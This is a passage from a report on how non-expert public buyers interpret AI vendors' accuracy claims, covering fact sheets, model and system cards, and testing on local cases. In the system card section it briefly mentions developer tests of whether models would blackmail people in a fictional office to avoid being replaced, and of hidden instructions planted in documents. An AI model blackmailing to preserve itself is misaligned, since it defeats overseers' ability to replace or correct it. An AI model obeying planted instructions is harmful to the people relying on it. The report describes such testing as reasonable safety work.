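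Vendors often avoid numbers and write that a chatbot "rarely" gives a wrong answer. Climate scientists also use words for probabilities in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the reports include a table defining them. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the reports on people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word in the sentence brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meaning, and this held across countries.

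In those experiments, people underestimated how confident the scientists were, so vague wording can make a good product look worse than it is. Adding a number, as in "rarely (in 4 of 1,000 test questions)", would be fairer to careful vendors and would make it harder for careless ones to obscure poor results. The climate panel had defined its terms, but a vendor's "rarely" has no agreed meaning, so readers have to rely on the number.

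#### Tables of errors for people who are not statisticians

AI developers usually present counts of a system's right and wrong answers in a confusion matrix, a two-by-two grid with the system's predictions along one side and the truth along the other. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues redesigned the grid using the example of an algorithm that predicts reoffending. They first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 to find out what confused them. Difficulties included understanding terms such as "false positive" and knowing which way to read the grid.

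The team then tested its alternatives online with 483 people. Replacing the technical terms with words from the case, such as "predicted to reoffend but did not", improved understanding. The layout that helped most was a flow chart that starts with all the defendants and splits them into branches, showing natural frequencies as a picture. In later work on how people choose between error trade-offs, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), the researchers used the flow chart together with a bar chart, the other leading design. They found that people comparing two systems also wanted totals, such as how many cases each system had flagged.

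The work by Shen and colleagues is the closest in this section to the document a procurement officer receives, because it is about an algorithm and public decisions. But its participants were members of the public who had no reason to care which algorithm was better.

### Trusting an output is different from judging a claim

Much of the research on officials and AI is about automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Buying a system is a different task. A caseworker sees the system's advice on one claimant and usually some other evidence in the file, while a buyer sees a summary of thousands of cases they know nothing about.

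In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge teachers with the help of a performance prediction that other evidence contradicted. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, including in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants.

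In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually alert.

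In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Adding an explanation made no difference to their trust.

None of this shows whether the same officials would read a vendor's accuracy figure correctly. A police officer with the local knowledge to overrule a bad recommendation on patrol could still vote to buy the system that produced it, because judging the vendor's offer requires an understanding of base rates. Someone who has that understanding could also judge the offer well but miss a bad recommendation on patrol.

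The experiments are relevant to a common sales claim, that a product is safe because a person reviews every decision. If reviewers mostly accept advice they already agree with, they will catch errors that surprise them and miss errors that fit their expectations. A buyer would need to know how accurate the staff and the system are together, which they can't infer from the system's accuracy alone.

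### From one reader to a purchasing committee

Studies of patients, students, doctors and the general public found the largest improvements, which came from facts boxes and natural frequencies. Akl and colleagues looked for experiments on policymakers as well as on patients and health professionals, but none of the 35 studies in their review involved policymakers. The effects probably go in the same direction for officials, since the direction has been much the same for doctors and patients, but their size may differ. Officials read a lot for work and may understand ordinary percentages better than the public does, in which case a new format would help them less.

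Most of these experiments also tested people reading a single page alone, while city committees discuss their scores. One member who understands the figure of 490 honest claimants may explain it to the others, or the committee may go along with a senior colleague who liked the demonstration. Experiments on single readers can't be used to predict which will happen.

Officials also have different incentives from the people who chose a heartburn drug, who were imagining their own heartburn. More than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany told economists that they had a good deal of discretion and hardly any outside incentives, so a buyer who misreads an error rate may never face any consequences. The vendor, who writes the offer and chooses the format, has a great deal to gain. An agency that wants to cut its fraud bill may also understand the table and still accept the 190 extra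 investigations.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Spohn and colleagues recruited their 1,713 officials by email. Researchers could recruit procurement staff the same way, send each person one of two randomly chosen versions of the same AI offer, and ask how many of the flagged claimants would be honest. About 90 people per version would be enough to detect a rise in correct answers from 25% to 45%. Testing whole committees would take several times as many people, because each committee counts as a single result.

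## Do system cards, model cards and vendor fact sheets help?

The tables and facts boxes in those experiments were designed so that readers would understand them. Officials who buy AI mostly get documents from developers and vendors, who also want to make sales and avoid lawsuits.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | Engineers deciding whether to use the model | From a page or two upwards |
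| System card | The model's developer | Safety researchers, regulators, journalists | From dozens of pages to well over 100 |
| Vendor fact sheet | The product's vendor | Government buyers | Short answers to a fixed list of questions |

Model cards are the oldest of the three. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish each model with a short account of its performance, so that people would know which uses suited it and which didn't. According to Google's *Model Cards*, many of the original headings are still used across the industry, but developers have needed new ones as models changed, and some cards are now part of much longer technical reports.

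Even short model cards suit engineers better than officials. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one person compared the standard card to the summary of an academic paper. Another thought it "fantastic for an engineer" but doubted that it covered what the engineer's client needed. A third said the cards aren't very informative because developers find them difficult to write.

### A benefits office reads a system card

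Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long. Anthropic has since replaced both models, but the card shows what such documents cover. A benefits office might consider a vendor's chatbot built on one of these models.

| The office's question | What the card offers |
|---|---|
| What did the developer train the model on? | Broad categories, such as public web pages and data from paid contractors |
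| Will it refuse dangerous requests? | Detailed test results |
| Could instructions hidden in a web page or document trick it? | Tests of such attacks on the model |
| Is it biased against some groups? | General bias tests, none of them on benefit claims |
| How often will it get our benefit rules wrong? | Nothing |
| How does the vendor's chatbot differ from the model? | Nothing |

Much of the card covers dangers that a benefits manager would never have thought of. Anthropic tested whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether they would use blackmail in a fictional office to avoid being replaced. It is reasonable for a developer to test these things and for a regulator to read about them. But the benefits manager has to get through many pages on them before finding that the card has no answer to the last two questions.

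Even a long model card won't include test results for a vendor's chatbot, because the developer finishes the card before the vendor builds the chatbot. The card is more useful to an agency that buys the developer's own chat assistant, because that product is much closer to what the developer tested. It can also help a city's IT staff, who may well want to know about instructions hidden in documents if residents will be uploading them.

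### What vendors write on a fact sheet

A vendor fact sheet describes the product itself, so it could supply what the system card can't. The best-known one in the US comes from the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public-sector organisations as members. Its form has 23 open questions, including what the system is for, what data the vendor trained it on and how well it performs. Vendors answer in free text, with no set style. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms, and a vendor has to submit one to join.

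For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, researchers collected 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They scored the sheets from 1 to 3 using criteria published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. A 1 meant the vendor disclosed little or nothing relevant, and a 3 meant it gave specific information.

Vendors did best at describing their product's purpose, with 16 of the 39 sheets scoring a 3. On training data, 22 sheets scored a 1. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned tens of thousands of images without saying what they showed. Ten sheets scored a 2, including one for a permit-checking tool trained on old project files from city permitting departments. That helps, but even vendors who gave answers like this rarely said which cities the files came from, which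 a city with unusual building rules would want to know.

The sheets scored worse on evaluation. Again 22 scored a 1, and this time none scored a 3. Vendors reported no performance results in 21 sheets, although 18 of those named or described a measure, such as accuracy. The remaining 18 of the 39 sheets gave some result, typically an overall score on the vendor's own private data ("90% response accuracy based on internal testing"). No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same cases.

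The 18 sheets with a measure but no number are the most likely to mislead a non-expert official. Anyone would notice a blank box, but a sentence about word error rate looks like an answer, and an official who doesn't know that word error rate is a number won't notice that the number is missing.

One office chatbot vendor reported "precision" of 79.5%, against a target of 90%. The vendor used the word to mean that an answer is correct and addresses what the person asked, but in statistics precision means positive predictive value, so an official who looked the term up would have found the wrong definition. Still, the vendor admitted that about one answer in five fell short of its own standard, which is more than most of the others told their customers. A competitor claimed only that its chatbot had shown "high accuracy" in internal tests. Vendors presumably know that a committee member comparing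 the two sheets could easily rate the second vendor higher.

Some vendors answered the performance question with business results. One reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time. Buyers want to know about time savings, but that range is close to the claim that the Manchester police trial failed to support, and a percentage on a fact sheet doesn't show whether anyone used a control group.

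The answers were scored by two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation, not by procurement officers. This makes the low scores more damning, because a claim with too little information for an expert to interpret is no use to a budget officer. But a score of 3 wouldn't have shown that a budget officer could understand the answer. All 39 vendors had chosen to submit a form to a coalition devoted to responsible AI, so vendors that didn't submit one may well disclose less.

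### Why vendors leave things out

Vendors told the interviewers that they worry about public records laws, which let anyone request documents a US government holds. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Whatever a vendor writes down could end up with a competitor. Vendors were most protective of their methods, such as how they write instructions for the underlying model. Small firms without in-house lawyers had more reason to be nervous.

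Many vendors also build on another company's model and can't inspect it. A company that rents access to GPT-4, for example, can't tell a city what data the model was trained on. Some vendors used the form to point out where their responsibility ended. Several interviewees suggested a menu of common models to pick from, because "everyone is using GPT".

These reasons explain the missing training data much better than the missing test results. A vendor that can't see inside GPT-4 can still ask its own chatbot 500 questions and count the wrong answers. Publishing an error rate of 8% doesn't reveal how the vendor achieved it. But a competitor, especially one that has published nothing, could quote the 8% in its own sales pitch, so even a vendor with a good product may benefit from withholding it. A vendor may also never have run a proper test, but we can't tell from the fact sheets how common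 that is.

The other part of the explanation is that vendors use the registry for marketing, since their answers may be the first thing a potential customer reads about the product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs", and others wrote that their products would revolutionise government or provide tireless and patient support. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. That is a sensible priority, but a vendor can describe how a product solves a problem without mentioning how often it fails.

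#### A way to start a conversation

The researchers conclude that the fact sheet works poorly for evaluating a product but better for starting a conversation with the vendor. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. An official can't judge the product from that answer, but can ask who reviews the cases, how many they see and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at one agency described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency and knew the form wouldn't be used against it. The agency and the vendor then worked together to improve the system.

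This is believable, and it fits how Rebecca, the IT director in the earlier city interviews, handled an unacceptable answer. But the evidence is weaker than the evidence on the 39 sheets. It comes from people active in the coalition, and the researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered for it during the study. Nobody compared purchases with and without a fact sheet to see whether the conversations produced better figures.

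The official also has to know what to ask next in a conversation. Jennifer, the privacy manager, had already asked for a number and received one. Purchasing rules usually restrict private talks with individual bidders during a formal competition, so officials have to either hold these conversations before they issue the solicitation or put their follow-up questions in writing.

The researchers advise governments to combine the form with pilots, tests or independent audits, rather than rely on it for rigorous technical evaluation. They also wonder whether a legal duty to disclose would make vendors more open or more guarded.

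### Are shorter documents easier to use?

Part of the problem with cards and fact sheets is missing information. Even when the information is there, its format might matter, and a few experiments have tested whether it does.

In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) describe a one-page card they designed to set out an AI system's benefits, risks, data and accuracy. They tested it on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each participant read the card for one supermarket system and a full report for another. The systems were a checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads licence plates. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against using the system.

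| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the report (out of 5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card (out of 5) | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time taken with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time taken with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

Members of the public who had the card wrote higher-rated emails than compliance experts who had the report, and took a little over half as long.

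Two members of the research team rated the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They looked at whether each email described how people would use the system, made a clear recommendation, named risks, proposed ways to reduce them, and was well written. Nobody had decided whether recommending or opposing the system was right, and an email could get full marks for either, so the scores can't show that the card led to better decisions.

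The scoring also favored the card, which places each risk next to a measure for reducing it, because raters gave higher marks to emails that linked the two. Compliance experts made only slightly more arguments with the card than with the report (an average of 3.26, up from 2.95), yet their scores rose by 1.28 points. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people copying a helpful layout. That is still useful to a city lawyer who has to write a memo quickly. But none of the five criteria covered performance figures, so someone could have misunderstood every accuracy figure on the card and still written a highly rated email.

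The team also wrote the long report that the card outperformed, so a different report might have done better. Some participants still missed having the long report. One developer called the card "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing from the big picture.

#### The housing benefit card

They may have been right to be suspicious. Bogucka and colleagues later made a sample card for an invented system that helps officials decide who gets housing benefit. The card gives a processing time of 90 seconds per application and two accuracy figures. Of the applicants the system approves, 85% are eligible (precision), and of the eligible applicants, the system approves 85% (recall, also called sensitivity). The card explains both measures in plain words, which makes it better in this respect than all the fact sheets in the GovAI study.

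An official can easily convert the card's figures into numbers of people. Out of 1,000 eligible applicants, the system approves 850 and misses 150. Those 850 are 85% of all approvals, so it also approves 150 people who aren't eligible.

The official can't learn from the card how many applications were in the test, which year or city they came from, or how many mistakes the present caseworkers make. If caseworkers miss 300 out of 1,000 eligible people, the system could be a great improvement, but if they miss 50, it would leave another 100 without help they are entitled to. The card also lists bias against marginalised communities as a risk, but it has only one precision figure and one recall figure for everybody. Details like these could go in the full report that the card links to, but an official who needed the short version probably won't open it.

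#### Feeling sure and trusting the product

Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, gave non-experts either the full model card of a real AI system or a shorter version. People given the full card could use it to answer questions about the AI, but they were less confident in their answers than people given shorter versions. They also rated the full card as less understandable than a short one.

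Those ratings and feelings don't show that readers of the short cards understood more, and being surer of an answer only helps if the answer is right. Most surprisingly, a short version made the AI itself seem less trustworthy, perhaps because readers wondered what the developer had left out. So a vendor that wants to look reliable has a reason to send the long document, even if officials find it harder to follow.

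#### One honest number

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested disclosure by observing people's choices in a small artificial market. In one task, participants had to decide whether a hotel review was fake, and they could hand the decision to any of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were bad and how much participants could see about each one.

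With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when many were bad. In another version, they saw each system's accuracy but not its data quality score, which represented how well the system would handle new cases. Seeing accuracy alone improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it helped less when bad systems made up most of the market.

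Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems but didn't use the good ones enough. They handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and ended up around 20% worse off than if they had handed over every decision. An official who reads a frank system card full of failed tests might also underuse a good system.

The participants in the experiment weren't officials, and they made quick decisions for themselves rather than signing a contract for a city. The accuracy scores they saw were also true, whereas on the GovAI form the vendor chooses the measure and the cases and reports the result itself, if at all. The experiment therefore supports giving buyers a reliable accuracy figure, but the fact sheets seldom provide one.

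### Recording what is missing

*Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) describes a public website that gathers published test results and shows, for every score, which details are undocumented. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group that runs the site, treats each published result as a claim and takes an empty field to mean that no claim was made. The site never estimates missing values, and it keeps developers' own results separate from those of outside testers.

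Treating vague answers as blank is a useful habit when reading any vendor document. A vendor that writes "high accuracy", for example, has not claimed any particular level of accuracy. Officials don't need statistics to do this, but they do need some confidence, since the vendor has technically answered the question.

The site has two versions of each page, one that shows researchers exactly which settings are missing and one that gives policy readers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People interviewed for the project liked it, and one said it saved a huge amount of time. The team has planned a proper study of how well readers use the site but hasn't done one yet.

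The team used the site to survey about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

- For 96.5% of the results it checked, at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test was missing.
- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the site looks for.
- For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one side had reported a score, either the developer or outside testers.

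The first two figures sound worse than they are. The settings most often missing were the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, and the maximum length of an answer. Both matter to a researcher who wants to rerun the test, but officials in a benefits office would rather know what the questions were. The 10.7% partly reflects how far the team has got in collecting detailed descriptions of the benchmarks. It had found them for only 211 of the 635, so the median benchmark had none.

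The third figure is more worrying for buyers. In the few cases where several organisations had tested the same model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. The site applies the same threshold to large and small benchmarks, so chance may explain some of these gaps. Even so, officials nearly always get a single score from a single source, which is less reliable than it looks. On 180 pairings that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside testers supplied about a sixth of them.

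EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* warns readers not to treat a missing value as a low score. This is good advice, because an official who rejects a model over an empty field may be rejecting a good one. The guide is less convincing when it describes an undisclosed detail as a claim "intentionally not made", because the developer may have forgotten to include it, or published it somewhere the site's software didn't look.

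For the benefits office, the site's main limitation is the same as that of system cards, because it doesn't cover the chatbot that a vendor has built on one of the models it lists. An official could use the site's information on models and benchmarks to check who had tested the underlying model and whether an impressive score came only from the developer, but the vendor would still have to supply everything else.

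Researchers have proposed other formats to fill particular gaps. An audit card would accompany an outside evaluation and record who carried it out, what access they had and who checked their work. With an honestly completed card, buyers of Evolv's weapon scanners would have known who paid for the testing. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) rewrote technical descriptions in plain language so that policy staff would understand enough to ask follow-up questions. They accept that the result has too little detail for AI researchers. They also argue that omitting the source of the training data can harm a policy audience more than the engineers who are the usual readers of model cards.

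### Short or long?

People read short documents, and the experiments suggest that they learn more from them than from long ones. But when writers shorten a document, they usually cut the conditions on a claim first, as happened in the summary of the British Copilot trial.

Long documents keep the conditions on a capability claim but leave the reader to find and interpret them. They also protect the developer. If it mentions a serious weakness on page 87 of a system card, it can truthfully tell an angry customer that it disclosed the problem. The official who didn't get to page 87 then looks careless, though few budget officers could have read and understood the whole card in the time they had. This can happen without bad faith, because a lawyer who reviews the document before publication will generally want to add a caveat and seldom has a reason to remove one.

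A sensible compromise is a short form backed by a long one, as in the card by Bogucka and colleagues. The short form must then include the conditions that could change a buyer's mind. The housing benefit card included a dozen rows about the data the system collects, as well as the legal basis of the system's risk rating. An additional line such as "tested on 400 applications from 2024, compared with two caseworkers" would have been more useful to a city than most of those rows.

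#### Can a tidy form make buyers too confident?

*Disclosure or Marketing?* warns that documentation can create an appearance of openness when buyers can't verify anything in it. This seems likely, but there is no direct evidence that it happens to officials. Nobody has given procurement staff the same weak claims in a neatly formatted document and in an ordinary sales letter to see which they believe. The nearest evidence is mixed. In the study by Bracamonte and colleagues, the short card left readers more confident in their own answers but more wary of the product.

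The larger danger may be that an official who finds a product in the GovAI Coalition's registry could reasonably assume that somebody has looked into it. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a vendor has completed its fact sheet, not whether the answers are accurate. Some councils may likewise assume that somebody has looked into the suppliers on a framework, and agencies already rely on security certificates in this way when they have no better evidence.

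Coalition members have discussed giving vendors a stamp of approval. The researchers advise the coalition not to base any certification on the fact sheets alone. More than half of the 39 vendors gave no performance result, so a product could earn a stamp for completed paperwork even if nobody outside the company has seen its error rate. The stamp would then give officials an easy reason to stop asking for the error rate.

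## Does testing on the buyer's own cases work better?

A buyer who can't get a believable error rate from the vendor can measure one. A deployment-specific evaluation tests the system with the kinds of cases, users and working conditions the buyer has. The smallest version needs a couple of hundred old files, two people who know the right answers, and a spreadsheet.

Testing on the buyer's own cases avoids several problems with published scores, because the buyer tests the product it would use, in the version on sale that month, on questions its own residents ask. Officials can still draw the wrong conclusion, mostly because they test too few cases and read too much into the result.

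### Testing software that sorts repair requests

Suppose a vendor offers a council some software that reads tenants' repair requests and sorts them into emergencies, which a crew must attend within 24 hours, and routine jobs. Call-centre staff do the sorting now.

The council starts by writing down the decision it has to make, such as whether the software should sort written requests while staff keep handling phone calls. A question this specific can be tested, unlike "Is this AI any good?", and it helps the council see which mistakes matter. Treating a gas leak as routine could kill someone, while treating a dripping tap as an emergency wastes a call-out.

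Someone then draws 200 requests at random from the past 12 months, so that the sample includes boilers that failed in January. If the council asks staff to pick examples instead, they will pick the memorable ones. Two surveyors mark each request as emergency or routine without seeing each other's answers or the software's, and a colleague settles the disagreements. If the surveyors disagree about 15 of the 200, the council knows that some requests have no clear answer and that it can't expect the software to score 99%.

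The vendor should not see these requests before the test. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for US federal agencies, gave similar advice in April 2025. According to GAO, OMB wants agencies to define their own test data, keep it from the vendor and make it as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. This is difficult when a product runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor then receives every test case, so the council can hold back some requests for later tests.

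The council sets a pass mark before anyone runs the software, because people who set it after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever the software scored. Here the council might allow at most 10 errors in 200 cases and require the software to miss no more emergencies than staff do now.

The council now runs the 200 requests through the software and compares its answers with what the call centre did at the time. These figures are invented:

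| | Call-centre staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies marked routine (of 20) | 1 | 4 |
| Routine jobs marked emergency (of 180) | 15 | 6 |
| All errors (of 200) | 16 | 10 |

The vendor could truthfully say that its software is 95% accurate and the staff only 92%. But the software fails the test because it missed four emergencies and the staff missed one. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* warns procurement teams that non-experts confuse accuracy with precision, and advises the teams to ask technical experts what each measure means for false positives and false negatives. A housing manager with a table like this one could work out most of that without an expert.

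The council also counts errors by group. Perhaps 30 of the 200 tenants wrote in a second language, and the software got 3 of their requests wrong (10%), compared with 7 of the other 170 (4%).

Testing on old files can't show whether staff will catch the software's mistakes or stop reading the requests. So the council gives the software to some call handlers for a month and measures the errors that remain after they check its answers. New cases can also differ from old ones, as Amsterdam found when its welfare model passed a fairness test on historical data and then failed on live applications.

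The council repeats the test when the vendor changes the product. Bennet (2026), in *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*, reports a Transportation Department adviser's estimate that model capabilities double roughly every seven months. It isn't clear what a doubling would mean for repair requests, but software that failed in the spring may well pass in the autumn. The council should date a failed result so that nobody cites it two years later as proof that the technology doesn't work.

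### How many cases are enough?

A test of 200 cases estimates the error rate less precisely than most people would guess. If the software makes no errors, its true error rate could still be about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). If it makes 10 errors, the best estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.7% to 9%.

| Cases tested | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | 95% range when 5% of the cases are wrong |
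|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.2% to 11% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.7% to 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

These ranges assume the council drew its cases at random. A thousand cases the vendor picked would give a narrow range around the wrong number.

Comparisons are uncertain too. In the repair example, the software made 10 errors and the staff made 16 on the same requests. Suppose both got the same 4 requests wrong, leaving 6 that only the software got wrong and 12 that only the staff got wrong. If the software and staff were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. The council therefore has only weak evidence that the software makes fewer errors overall.

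The uncertainty is greater for missed emergencies, the mistakes that matter most, because the sample contains so few emergencies. Missing 4 of 20 gives a miss rate of 20%, with a range from 8% to 42%. The council could narrow this range by collecting 200 emergencies from crews' records of the past year. If the software missed 40 of those, the range would be 15% to 26%. A sample of only emergencies can't give the overall error rate, so the council would combine the two results, weighting them by the real share of emergencies, about one in ten. The council could also collect more cases from tenants who write in a second language, since 3 errors in 30 could mean an error rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 26%.

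A random sample of cases is almost useless for measuring how well software detects something rare. In an office where 2% of benefit claims are fraudulent, 200 random claims contain about 4 frauds. Software that catches all 4 might catch only about half of the frauds across all claims.

Whether software passes also depends partly on luck. If the limit is 10 errors in 200 requests, software with a true error rate of 8% would pass about 7% of the time, and software with a true error rate of 4% would fail about 18% of the time. A lucky pass becomes more likely as more vendors are tested. If three vendors all sell software with an 8% error rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. A council can guard against this by testing the winner again on 200 new requests.

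Small tests are still useful for catching terrible products, though they don't help buyers much in choosing between two decent ones. If a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong, 20 questions will expose at least one mistake about 99% of the time.

### When a hospital checked the developer's figures

Medicine has one of the clearest examples of a buyer's own data contradicting the developer's figures. Epic, a US maker of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model's AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for COMPAS, was 0.76 to 0.83.

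In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert setting within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Changing the alert threshold lets a hospital catch more cases or get fewer false alarms, but it doesn't change the AUC, so this kind of tuning can't explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, so the 2021 result doesn't describe what Epic sells now.

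Timing may explain part of the gap. Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues, also at Michigan, found in 2024 that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so predictions made after that could reflect their suspicion, and a warning at that point is of little use to them.

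Any buyer can make the same mistake. If the council in the repair example lets the software read the crew's notes along with the tenant's message, the software will get an excellent score that doesn't show how well it sorts new requests.

Local tests sometimes confirm the developer's claims. COMPAS, for example, ranked defendants in Broward County about as well as its developer's own study had suggested. Journals and journalists are more interested in failed claims than confirmed ones, so the published examples probably exaggerate how often local results disappoint. Still, a hospital probably could not have learned that the model's AUC was 0.63 on its own patients without testing it on them.

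### What US agencies did

In the clearest success GAO describes, Veterans Affairs dropped SoKat, its tool for spotting suicidal thoughts in survey answers, before it went into production. Officials might well have kept it if they had asked only whether it could find worrying answers, and not whether it beat the tools they already had.

Maven's small trial contracts with several vendors also let officials find out what they had forgotten to specify. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts, so they can compare what the vendors deliver with what users need.

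GAO found that staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) never recorded that their damage-assessment model confused types of dwelling, and that the agency chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026. Testing the model on 50 images from each kind of region, and counting the errors by dwelling type, would have given FEMA a page of results to give the next team.

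#### Testing through USAi

The General Services Administration (GSA) has gone furthest in repeating its tests. It runs a set of reliability tests on models before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, the shared platform described earlier. According to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025), every model must undergo three evaluations before agencies can try it. One checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, one measures how well the model answers questions, and the third is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Agencies can then compare models side by side and see which have the highest and lowest bias scores.

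GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said agencies can look at GSA's evaluations and make sure that a model is "fit for their purpose", as quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027*. The evaluations can help an agency narrow its choice of models. But testing whether a model drafts good letters about veterans' benefits requires letters that GSA doesn't have, so the agency needs to run that test itself. USAi makes this easier because staff can try the models on their ordinary work. They also need to count the mistakes, or they will have only an impression of how often a model is wrong.

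In March 2026 GSA brought in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests leading models. The planned support is almost exactly what a non-expert official needs. In its announcement, GSA promised help choosing and interpreting benchmarks, hands-on tests "within real federal workflows", and guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the two bodies will create tools to measure a system's performance once it is in use.

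The centre may struggle to deliver it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it has stopped publishing its research. The work with GSA may still be going on, but agencies can't learn from test results that aren't shared with them.

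Whitman said in February 2026 that GSA would publish a report on USAi's first six months, because "we owe the public some transparency", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). The report does not seem to have come out yet. Whitman described data on which agencies use the tools, what they use them for, how many people use them and how the tools affect the agencies' work. Data on the effects would be the most useful to other buyers, but effects are also the hardest to measure, as the British trials of Copilot showed.

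MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year. In September GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of use (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). In his pitch for USAi, GSA's AI architecture lead, Ryan Palmer, said that agencies used to run separate pilots and solve the same problems repeatedly, and that GSA now handles the purchasing and testing so that their teams can "just rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*).

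Palmer is right that 80 agencies shouldn't each test the same model for hate speech. But an agency that adopts a model without trying it on its own cases is still relying on a general test, GSA's instead of the vendor's. GSA's test is more trustworthy because GSA didn't build the models, although it now has a platform to pay for, which gives it some interest in agencies signing up.

### Why don't more buyers do this?

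The basic test takes little staff time. If two surveyors spend three minutes each on 200 repair requests, the marking takes 20 hours in total. Removing personal details, running the software and adding up the results might take one person another week. That is a small expense beside a $1 million contract but too much for a $20 subscription, for which an hour with 20 difficult questions is more sensible. The month-long trial with real staff costs more, so it makes sense to save it for products that have passed the test on old files.

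A shortage of experts is a more serious problem. GAO found that all five agencies it interviewed had trouble working out how to test AI, both before and after awarding a contract. However, the people who know whether a leaking pipe is an emergency already work for the council. The council needs a statistician for a day or two to plan the sample and check the arithmetic, and a local university could probably lend one. The mistakes a beginner would miss are in the planning, such as letting the software see the crew's notes.

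Official guidance is being drafted, but it isn't written for beginners. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a four-stage draft method for designing a test around an organisation's own goals. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and a finished assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks". NIST asked procurement specialists to comment on the draft.

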